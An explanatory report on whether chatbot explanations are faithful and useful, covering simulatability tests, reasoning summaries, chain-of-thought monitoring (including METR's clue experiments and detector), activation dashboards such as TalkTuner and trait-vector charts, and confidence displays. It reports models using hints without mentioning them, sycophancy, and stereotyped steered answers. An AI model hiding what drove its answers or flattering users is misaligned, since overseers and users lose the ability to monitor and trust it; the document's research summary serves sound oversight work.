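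Training can raise scores on these tests. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a method in which one model begins a line of reasoning, several others have to finish it, and the first is rewarded if the others can follow its reasoning. This improved results on hint, early-stopping and inserted-mistake tests, and made answers more accurate. The gains on the tests are more believable because the method rewards clarity rather than success on the tests themselves. However, other models may be able to follow the first model's reasoning even if that reasoning did not produce its answer.

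All these tests are indirect, and they can give conflicting results for the same model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, concludes that validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

### Predicting the next answer

Users may care more about what the model will do next than about what happened inside it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether someone who reads a model's explanation can predict its answers to related questions, a property called *counterfactual simulatability*.

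In one of their examples, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is uncommon. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, it said pork belly was not hard to find.

Chen and colleagues call the share of correct predictions *precision*:

precision = predictions that match the model's answers ÷ questions on which the explanation allows a prediction

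Suppose the woman asks about ibuprofen, and her chatbot advises against it because anti-inflammatory painkillers can raise blood pressure. A friend reads this and tries to predict the chatbot's advice on five other products.

| Product | Friend's prediction | Chatbot's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Naproxen (anti-inflammatory) | Avoid | Avoid |
| Diclofenac (anti-inflammatory) | Avoid | Avoid |
| Ketoprofen (anti-inflammatory) | Avoid | Avoid |
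| Ibuprofen under a brand name | Avoid | Safe |
| Paracetamol (not an anti-inflammatory) | No prediction | Safe |

Paracetamol doesn't count, because the explanation implies nothing about it. The friend was right about three of the other four, so the precision is 75 per cent. The miss suggests that the chatbot is reacting to the drug's name as well as to its type.

The explanation that two drugs "act on different pathways" is worse. The friend can't use it to predict the chatbot's advice on any other painkiller, so its precision can't be calculated.

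High precision can also overstate how much an explanation helped, because the friend might have guessed some answers without it. If the friend would have got two of the four right from the ibuprofen answer alone, the explanation raised precision by 25 percentage points, from 50% to 75%. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has predictors make two attempts, first without the explanation and then with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses two phases, with both people and language models as predictors.

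Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 80 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would give 50. They found no clear difference in precision between explanations written before the answer and those written afterwards, although they had expected the earlier ones to be more precise because the model could use them to reach the answer. Both models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

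Their most useful result is that people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision. When they compared four explanations of each answer, the correlation was about 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method. Careless ratings can't explain this, because different raters' scores had a correlation of nearly 0.4. The precision scores are also noisy, because each rests on a handful of questions, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher. But a company that selected its explanations by user approval would apparently have gained almost nothing in precision.

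An explanation can be simulatable or faithful without being both. Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would be a perfectly faithful explanation that no human could use. A false account can also predict well, as Ptolemy's astronomy did despite putting the Earth in the wrong place. GPT-4 may have relied on the scarcity of pork when it answered about the BLT, then failed to apply the same reasoning to pork belly. If so, its explanation was faithful to the first answer but useless for predicting the second. For someone deciding how far to rely on a chatbot's future answers, an explanation that doesn't help predict them is a more serious problem than one that is unfaithful.

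### What users see

Commercial products often show their users less than the researchers in these experiments had. Anthropic's developer documentation states that developers receive a summary of the reasoning, never the raw chain of thought, and that many models omit even the summary by default. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* likewise states that its hosted models don't offer the raw text. A forum post, *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*, quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that developers receive summaries only if they ask for them.

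Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two models in Anthropic's 2025 study, returned its full reasoning. For the Claude 4 models that followed, AWS's *Extended thinking* tells customers who want the full reasoning to contact their account team.

Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that a different model writes the summary. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse, and claims in *Extended thinking* that they preserve the key ideas. The second claim is hard for a customer to check without the full trace. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares Claude models' summaries with the full traces. It found that the traces were about five times as long, and that some summaries gave the answer too early or turned a hedged recollection into a definite value.

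Leaving out a hedge is the more worrying of these faults. If a trace reads "I think the limit is 40 milligrams, but I'm not sure" and the summary gives the limit as 40 milligrams, the reader loses a good reason to check the figure.

A summary can also omit a deciding factor that the trace included. If traces include the factor in three cases out of four, and summaries keep it in two out of three of those, the reader will learn of it only half the time. A company could truthfully report that its summaries match its traces and still leave its users with an unfaithful explanation.

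Many people read only the answer, which reveals even less than the reasoning trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the traces and answers from his experiment separately for words connected with the hint. Of 10,506 responses that followed a hint, 32.4 per cent contained such words in both the trace and the answer, 55.4 per cent only in the trace, and 11.8 per cent in neither.

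The word search probably exaggerates the difference. It counted ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which may well appear by chance in a trace thousands of words long. The prompt also required the models to select one answer, so they had little reason to discuss the professor in their replies. Still, in one model's 819 responses, the trace contained hint words 93 per cent of the time and the answer never did, so someone who read only the answers would have seen no sign of the hint.

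### When an unfaithful trace is still evidence

Developers, unlike users, read traces to catch models misbehaving. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another model. A trace can be monitorable without being a complete or honest account, because even a misleading trace can contain clues to the model's behaviour.

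OpenAI's researchers concluded in December 2025 that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Reading the reasoning traces worked much better than reading only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. The exception most relevant to ordinary users was a test for detecting sycophancy, on which monitorability was very low.

Developers have also warned that the ability to monitor traces may not last. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called trace monitoring valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Findings about one model's traces therefore need to be tested again on the next model.

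*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (METR, 2025) makes the best case that unfaithful traces can still be useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposes treating the trace as a scratchpad rather than as testimony. If a model needs to write out its working to reach an answer, that working will appear in the trace, even if the model omits other things. But a model can use a simple hint, such as "the answer is B", without writing anything about it.

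To test this, METR's researchers gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers, so a model that answered correctly must have used the clue. The clues ranged from trivial to fairly intricate, such as a sum hidden in a line of code. Among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complicated to use without written reasoning, the researchers found three in which that reasoning plausibly hid what the model had done.

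Under their relaxed standard, a trace counted as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. A trace that attributed the numbers to a dream but then did the right sum with them would pass. Under a stricter standard, which required the model to admit to using the clue, models were unreliable even when the clues were complex. The relaxed standard is reasonable for a monitor who wants to know what a model did, but less so for a user who believes the story about the dream.

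METR's researchers also built a detector, another model that read the traces to determine whether each run had used a clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used one and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. These rates are high, but the detector's usefulness depends on how common the behaviour is. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others. Only about one alarm in five would be correct, which a developer with staff to review the alarms could accept.

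The detector did almost as well with trivial clues, which seems to contradict the scratchpad theory. It probably did so because the maths problems were so hard. A correct answer to such a problem normally comes with a long derivation, so a trace without one is suspicious even if it never mentions a clue. With the woman's question about her painkiller, however, two sentences on drug pathways look like a complete argument whether or not the chatbot relied on them, and a remark about her sister can influence the model without it writing anything down.

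An unfaithful trace is still good evidence when the behaviour takes several written steps, or when the trace lacks working that an honest answer would have included. It is also useful whenever the reader can check the argument directly, as with the factors of 8,633. Even a faithful trace needs such checks because, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* points out, a trace can accurately report what a model relied on and still be wrong.

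## Showing users the model's internal state

A chatbot's written explanation can omit what decided its answer, so some researchers read the model's activations instead. They look for a pattern in these numbers that correlates with a property such as sycophancy or the model's guess about the user's age, and show the pattern's strength on a dial or chart beside the chat. The woman with the painkiller might see a sycophancy dial rise when she mentions that her sister takes both drugs.

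Such a dial doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes about itself. But somebody has to decide which pattern to call sycophancy and where to put zero on the scale, and they can get either decision wrong.

### TalkTuner

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built an early prototype called TalkTuner. It shows what a language model has inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change those inferences. The prototype used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta.

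To find these inferences, the researchers needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew. No suitable collection was available, so they had two language models invent 13,900 conversations, instructing them, for example, to make the user male. GPT-4 then guessed each invented user's characteristics from the text. Its guesses matched the labels 88 per cent of the time for age, 93 per cent for gender and 95 per cent for socioeconomic status, but it could not judge education unless the conversation stated it. The researchers dropped non-binary users because gender identity was confused with sexual orientation in the generated data and the resulting classifiers.

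They then trained linear probes. At the end of each conversation they added the words "I think the gender of this user is", as if the chatbot had begun to say so, and recorded the activations at that point. A probe multiplies each of these 5,120 numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training finds weights that separate, for example, conversations labelled "female" from the rest. The best probes were right between 94 and 98 per cent of the time on invented conversations held back from training.

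Asking the chatbot directly worked much less well. When the researchers asked it for the user's gender, it declined to answer in 88 per cent of conversations, saying it could not make assumptions. In one such case, they found the correct gender in the model's middle layers, but the last two layers had overridden it. A dashboard can therefore show an inference that the chatbot won't state.

To change an inference, TalkTuner shifts the activations:

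new activations = x + N × v

The direction v represents a characteristic such as high socioeconomic status, and N sets the size of the shift. To test this, the researchers took 30 questions per characteristic, generated two answers to each with opposite settings, and asked GPT-4 which answer suited which kind of user. GPT-4 was right at least 93 per cent of the time. Some of the effects would be hard to notice without a comparison. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's status set to low it claimed that there were no direct flights.

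The dials and the controls use different probes. The dial probes read the model's state after the added words "I think the gender of this user is", which are absent when the model answers a real question. The control probes were trained on the model's state at the end of the user's message, and they were better at changing answers. The two kinds of probe were almost equally accurate on the invented conversations. But on comments by 3,044 Reddit users, the dial probe identified gender with 85 per cent accuracy and the control probe with 70 per cent; guessing would give 50. The dial may therefore show an estimate that the model produces when prompted for one, which could differ from whatever shapes its reply.

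### What 19 people made of it

Chen and colleagues asked 19 people to use TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a holiday and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard matched people's own accounts of their age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average.

This is less impressive than it sounds. All 19 participants had degrees, 11 were women, and all belonged in the "adult" age group unless one of the two over 35 was over 64. A dashboard that showed "adult, female, college-educated" to everyone would therefore have been right 86 per cent of the time.

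Averaged over all turns, the dashboard was right 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women. The researchers warn that the sample is too small to establish a difference. Only six women had conversations of more than four turns, and the dashboard misclassified three of them. It labelled one woman as a man when she asked for camping ideas, and another as a man with little schooling when she said she didn't own any dresses.

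A dial can also show the model's state correctly when the model is wrong about the user. One man complained that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that it had classified him as a woman. The display worked as it should, but the reading counts as an error in the accuracy figures because they are based on comparing the dashboard with the user. The figures therefore can't be used to tell whether an error came from the dial or the model.

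Ten participants said their trust depended on whether the dashboard was right about them, and several trusted the chatbot more when the dashboard was right. Trust often fell when participants discovered stereotyped answers by using the controls. One woman got better answers by setting her gender to male, and three participants found the chatbot gave more detailed answers to a man. When one man's socioeconomic status was set to low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

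Users had better reason to lose trust than to gain it. Someone who changes only the gender setting and gets a worse answer has direct evidence that the chatbot does not treat men and women equally. But a chatbot that correctly infers that a man is 30 and has a doctorate can still give him an exercise plan that injures his back.

### Turning a trait into a score

Two studies from the MIT Media Lab displayed the chatbot's own traits instead of its guesses about the user. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested a chart that people consulted while designing a chatbot. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested a chart that changed during the conversation.

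Both used trait vectors, which need far fewer examples than TalkTuner's probes. For empathy, the method is:

1. Have a language model write five pairs of instructions, one of each pair asking for compassion and the other for detachment, and 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job.
2. Give the chatbot every combination of instruction and situation, and record its activations during the 400 replies.
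3. Have another model check that each reply shows the intended trait, and discard those that don't.
4. Average the activations for the empathetic replies and for the unempathetic ones, and subtract the second average from the first.

The result is the trait vector, v. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) builds vectors for 240 traits in much the same way.

During a conversation, the 2026 display takes the activations at the end of the user's message, a, just before the chatbot starts to reply. The trait's score is:

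s = (a · v) ÷ |v|²

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in a by the matching number in v and adds the results. The bottom is the squared length of v, which makes scores for different traits easier to compare.

Suppose a model has only two activations. They average (1, 0) in empathetic replies and (−3, −3) in unempathetic ones, so the difference v is (4, 3) and |v|² is 4² + 3² = 25. In a new conversation, the activations are (1, −3).

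| State of the model | Activations | a · v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average empathetic reply | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.16 |
| New conversation | (1, −3) | −5 | −0.20 |
| Halfway between the averages | (−1, −1.5) | −8.5 | −0.34 |
| Average unempathetic reply | (−3, −3) | −21 | −0.84 |

The new conversation is closer to the average empathetic reply than to the average unempathetic one, but the interface would label it "unempathetic", as it does every conversation that scores below zero. The formula compares the activations with zero, which may be far from the midpoint between the two kinds of reply.

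The score also leaves out any difference between conversations that doesn't lie along v. A model with activations of (−2, 1) would also score −0.20, although its state is quite different.

Finally, the researchers divide positive scores by the highest score from simulated conversations, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. If the lowest was −1, the new conversation would appear as 20 per cent unempathetic. This rescaling doesn't move zero, so it can't correct a misplaced zero.

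### Designing a chatbot with a display

In the 2025 study, 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. They predicted how strongly it would show various traits and then talked to it for up to ten minutes. About half saw a circular chart of its trait scores before they began talking.

Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than its scores indicated. Karny and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably anticipate a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions.

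But people's predictions rose and fell with the scores on all 15 traits, so they had a fair idea of which instructions would produce more empathy. They misjudged how much empathy there would be, though the two scales may not have been comparable. The highest possible score came from instructions that a language model had written to be as empathetic as possible, and a participant who rated her chatbot 8 out of 10 for empathy had probably never imagined a chatbot that extreme.

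The chart didn't change how people designed their chatbots. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't, and the finished chatbots had similar scores. Those who saw the chart were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet they rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, and most wanted to use it again.

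Participants who saw the chart also trusted their chatbots more, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 in the other group (p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues attribute this to the chart, but the evidence is weak, because the group that saw it had reported slightly more trust beforehand and the change in trust did not differ detectably between the groups. If the chart did raise trust, that would be worrying, because it did not improve the chatbots.

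Some of the scores were also unreliable. To check them, the researchers had a language model write instructions asking for each trait at five levels, and measured how well the scores followed the requested level. The level accounted for 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but 56 or 57 per cent for sycophancy and encouragement. Hallucination was the least reliable of the eight, at only 34 per cent, and the 2026 study left it out. A reliable hallucination dial would be the most useful one for the woman with the painkiller.

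### Judging a chatbot after ten minutes

The 2026 study was larger and better designed. Its 246 participants each had two ten-minute conversations, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a chatbot told to be bold and willing to play any character. Nobody saw a display in the first conversation. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

- 81 people saw only a list of traits and their definitions.
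- 85 saw a static chart, calculated from the chatbot's instructions before the conversation began.
- 80 saw a chart that changed after each message, with a history of the scores and alerts about large changes.

Before and after each conversation, people rated the chatbot on six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and compared them with the trait scores:

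error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six traits)

People's error in the first conversation was roughly 0.6, which is what someone would get if all their ratings were 0.6 away from the scores.

In the second conversation, people who saw either chart made smaller errors than people who saw none (d = −0.36, where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations). If the errors follow a bell curve, the average person with a chart did better than about 64 per cent of people without one. The charts helped mainly with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores changed more during conversations.

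The changing chart also beat the static one (d = −0.32), but this result is less certain. It held when the researchers compared people's ratings with the average score over the whole conversation, their main measure, but not when they used the first or last score. They had not registered their hypotheses in advance, and the result was only moderately significant (p = 0.037). The changing chart also came with a history and alerts, so the experiment can't show which feature helped.

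Only people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour. Karny and colleagues suggest that the charts tempered overconfidence. But the rise was barely significant (p = 0.046), and they don't report testing whether the change in confidence differed between the groups. Trust also rose only among people without a chart, which makes it harder to believe the 2025 finding that a chart increases trust.

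### The participant who disagreed with the dial

The study's main weakness is that the researchers judged people's ratings against the same scores the charts displayed. If a bathroom scale always reads five kilos too high, people who watch it all week will estimate their average reading more accurately than people who don't, but will estimate their actual weight less accurately.

One participant, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator. They saw the chart changing but chose to judge the replies by reading them. P224 found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's empathy score was below zero on every turn and averaged −0.38. The study counts this as a large error, although the researchers acknowledge that the replies read as supportive.

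Karny and colleagues deny that people with charts did better because they could see the answers. They argue that participants had to judge the whole conversation, which meant combining information from many turns into an understanding of the chatbot. This reply is weak because the changing chart came with a history of each trait's scores, and participants could estimate the average by eye without understanding the chatbot.

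They have a better argument for using activations. A chatbot might agree with a user at the expense of the facts, and the score could reveal this even if nothing in the reply did. A user who judged only by the text would then be wrong. This makes sense for sycophancy, because a reader can't always tell a sincere answer from a flattering one. It makes less sense for empathy, which mostly consists of how the chatbot responds. If P224's chatbot gave kind replies throughout, it is hard to see what a hidden lack of empathy would be, unless it made the chatbot more likely to turn cold later, which researchers could test but this study didn't.

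The score itself may have been wrong. If zero is misplaced, as in the example with two activations, a fairly warm chatbot might score −0.38. The researchers' simulations hint that zero is misplaced. Messages meant to bring out empathy raised the score by nearly 0.7, while messages meant to bring out the opposite lowered it by about 0.1. Ordinary conversations could already have scored near the bottom of the scale, though it could also be hard to make the model cold.

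Alternatively, the vector may track something other than empathy. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out that trait vectors could capture a pattern of behaviour or only the wording that usually expresses it. An empathy vector built from replies to people in distress might respond to consoling language, which rarely suits advice about audiobooks.

The researchers tested their scores before the study. They repeated the 2025 check with ten levels of each trait, and the requested level accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation in scores for all six traits. Three people, one of them an author of the study, also rated a sample of the instructions and came within about one point in ten of the intended level. But the first check can't detect a misplaced zero, because scores can rise steadily with empathy wherever zero is. The three people rated the instructions, not the chatbot's replies,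 so their ratings don't show that people find the replies unempathetic when the dial reads "unempathetic".

Other results also cast doubt on the scores as a measure of behaviour. In the first conversation, people's errors increased after they had talked to the chatbot, from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing one. Karny and colleagues take this to mean that reading a chatbot's replies doesn't teach people how it behaves, but a simpler explanation is that the scores don't reflect its behaviour. The sycophancy score was particularly unresponsive. Messages designed to make the ordinary assistant sycophantic raised the score by an average of only 0.06.

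Some evidence supports the scores. Another participant, P146, saw only the static chart, which showed a mildly empathetic assistant, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" just from reading the conversation. That judgment was consistent with the updated scores, which P146 couldn't see and which had fallen to an average of −0.51 over the last part of the conversation. However, the researchers chose these participants from opposite ends of the range of errors, so their cases don't show how often readers' judgments match the scores.

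Vectors have also failed a check against a separate measure. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) used vectors meant to strengthen personality traits in a model, then gave the model a standard personality questionnaire. On average across five traits, applying the vector for a trait lowered the model's score for that trait. Routine checks had not revealed the problem, according to the paper.

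A better experiment would have people who had never seen the chart read the conversations and rate the replies, then use their ratings as the standard. It would also test for unwarranted trust by giving some participants a fake chart with random readings, like the placebo explanations in earlier experiments.

### Long conversations and larger models

Karny and colleagues want their display to warn people when a chatbot's behaviour drifts during a long conversation, but the meaning of a dial on the display may also change as the conversation goes on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind, using the model Gemma 3, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

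Researchers gave a model basic science questions, each with a true and a false answer, and found a direction in its activations that separated the two. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Afterwards, the direction still worked for basic science, but it had reversed for questions about chakras, so false answers registered as factual. A "factuality" dial based on this direction would have misled users in the conversation where they needed it.

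The researchers had tried to prevent this by choosing a direction that still worked when they told the model it was "opposite day" and asked it to give wrong answers. They tested only a few conversations, and a story that was clearly fiction had much less effect. But a display is vulnerable when a chatbot plays a role over many turns, which is also when Karny and colleagues most want people to use one. Controls like TalkTuner's could have the same problem, because Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing the activations in a fixed direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

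The reversal was strong in the largest version of Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version, and almost absent in the 4-billion version. The MIT studies used models from a different family with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so they may have avoided a problem that larger models would have. Their ten-minute conversations were also too short to show how a dial works over weeks of use, which is when many of the harms from companion chatbots appear.

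Trait vectors also have to be built separately for each model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which used them to audit open-weight models, argues that a map of how traits relate to one another is more useful than a set of sliders. It leaves open whether such a map would still be accurate for another model or after further training. A company that replaced its model would have to rebuild and retest its dials, or users might keep relying on readings that no longer measured anything.

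### Who controls the dial

TalkTuner and the MIT displays are research prototypes. The nearest public equivalent that Karny and colleagues describe is a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a platform for researchers and others with technical knowledge. The demonstration lets people explore how far a model has moved from its usual character as a helpful assistant, but it covers only that property.

The prototypes used open-weight models because the researchers needed access to the activations. The company that runs a commercial chatbot would normally have to calculate and display the scores. As Karny and colleagues warn, the company could lower the sycophancy reading to make the chatbot look safer. A user couldn't detect this from the dial, so the dial would not show that the chatbot is trustworthy unless an outsider could check its readings.

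Showing users what a model has inferred about them also raises a privacy problem. Seven of the 19 participants in the TalkTuner study worried about their privacy, and some feared that companies would use the inferences to target advertisements. One participant said that if the chatbot was going to have a model of her anyway, she would rather see it and be able to correct it.

She has a point, but displaying a model's guesses about a user also creates a privacy risk. A probe turns a guess about the user's income, otherwise scattered across thousands of numbers that nobody reads, into a labelled figure that a company can store, sell or hand over to a court. The company could reduce this risk by calculating the figure only when the user asks for it and then deleting it, though users would again have to trust that it had done so.

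## Confidence displays and prompts to think first

A figure such as "80 per cent confident" beside a chatbot's answer estimates how likely that answer is to be right, which a dial showing how sycophantic the chatbot has become does not. Other designs leave the judgement to the user but make her think before she can accept the answer, for instance by having her write down her own first.

### Calibration and discrimination

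Stated confidence is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers given 80 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To be useful, it must also discriminate, meaning that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

A system can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all. Suppose three chatbots answer the same 100 questions about drugs, and each gets 80 right. Chatbot A gives every answer a confidence of 80 per cent. Chatbot B gives 50 answers a confidence of 98 per cent, of which 49 are right, and the other 50 a confidence of 62 per cent, of which 31 are right. Chatbot C divides its answers as B does, but gives the first group a confidence of 100 per cent and the second 90 per cent.

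| | Marks | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot B | 98% or 62% | 0 | 0.78 |
| Chatbot C | 100% or 90% | 0.15 | 0.78 |

To calculate the calibration error, researchers group the answers by their marks and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

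For chatbot C, this is 0.5 × |1 − 0.98| + 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.62| = 0.15. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher mark than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

A gives every answer the same mark, so its marks don't help the woman with the painkiller decide which answers to check with a pharmacist, even though they are accurate. Anyone who knows C's record can correct its exaggerated marks by reading "90 per cent" as 62 per cent, but no such correction would make A's marks useful.

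### The gap between models' confidence and users'

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which can serve as its confidence, but chatbots don't usually display it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with the confidence of people who could see only the model's written explanation. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 exam or trivia questions, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

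The models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates did so with an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60. Most of the useful information in the models' confidence therefore didn't reach the reader.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers spread the questions across levels of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent right and PaLM2 only 50, which may be worse than people expected from ordinary use. The gap in AUC is harder to explain this way, because adding ten points to every estimate would leave the AUC unchanged.

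In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations ranging from about nine words to about a hundred. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". A company could therefore raise trust in its chatbot simply by lengthening its explanations.

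These explanations also expressed low, medium or high confidence, regardless of the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when it was low. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. No participant had used a chatbot whose wording reliably matched its confidence, and people might pay even more attention to hedges they had learned were informative.

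Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates but not their decisions. People who saw exam questions also chose an answer themselves, and in 82 per cent of cases they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39 per cent of the time. Learning that an answer is doubtful does little to help people who have no better source of answers.

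When people consult several AI systems, one system's 90 per cent may not mean the same as another's. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI systems. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87 per cent. When teams revised an answer on the basis of confidence scores, they were right only 52.3 per cent of the time. That figure is imprecise because such revisions were rare, but Gor and colleagues also found that confidence scores were little better than chance when people and AI disagreed.

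### Saying "I'm not sure"

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers 4 per cent of the time when they began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88 per cent with "I'm sure it's". The figure for "I'm fairly sure it's" was 68 per cent, although it means much the same as "pretty sure". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. But a blunt hedge can evidently make people disregard almost all the answers it introduces, including correct ones.

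*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found a milder effect in a more realistic setting. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, worded either in the first person or impersonally.

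| | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Desire to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges made people more accurate. The averages imply that people accepted about 52 per cent of the wrong answers with hedges and 67 per cent without them, and well over 90 per cent of the right answers either way. These estimates are rough because the averages come from separate statistical models, but they suggest that the hedges reduced overreliance without making people reject many more right answers.

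That is surprising, because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to check other sources. People shown first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of unhedged ones. They were about equally accurate on both kinds, so the hedges may have made them more careful with every answer. Over months of use, people would probably learn to ignore hedges placed at random.

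Kim and colleagues conclude that wording matters, because only the first-person hedges had a significant effect on accuracy. However, the two wordings did not differ significantly in accuracy or agreement. People were less inclined to use the system when it used the wording that produced the highest accuracy.

### Warning users in advance

A company could instead describe a system's limitations once, before anyone uses it. Ventura and colleagues did this when they warned one group about blurred and rotated photographs. That group trusted the skin-cancer program's predictions more than people who had seen no examples did, with an average of 73 out of 100 compared with 67.

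People may have taken the warning as a sign of honesty, or the warning itself may have had no effect. The warned group had also seen examples of a confident and an unconfident prediction, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw such examples without the warning. Like certification, a warning of this kind wouldn't show people which predictions to doubt, even if it worked.

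### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt their own snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the same idea, known as cognitive forcing, to advice from AI. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75 per cent of the time. The researchers tested three forcing designs:

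- *On demand*: people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- *Update*: people answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- *Wait*: people saw the suggestion after 30 seconds, during which a message said that the AI was processing the image.

For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, in one version with the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain. Others had no AI. The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

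| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse with it than without any AI. Overall scores rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the 19-point gain on those would alone have raised the overall score by nearly five points. This implies that people did about five points worse when the AI was right. That drop could be due to chance, but forcing may have made people reject good advice along with the bad. Displaying the AI's confidence did not detectably improve results over the explanation alone.

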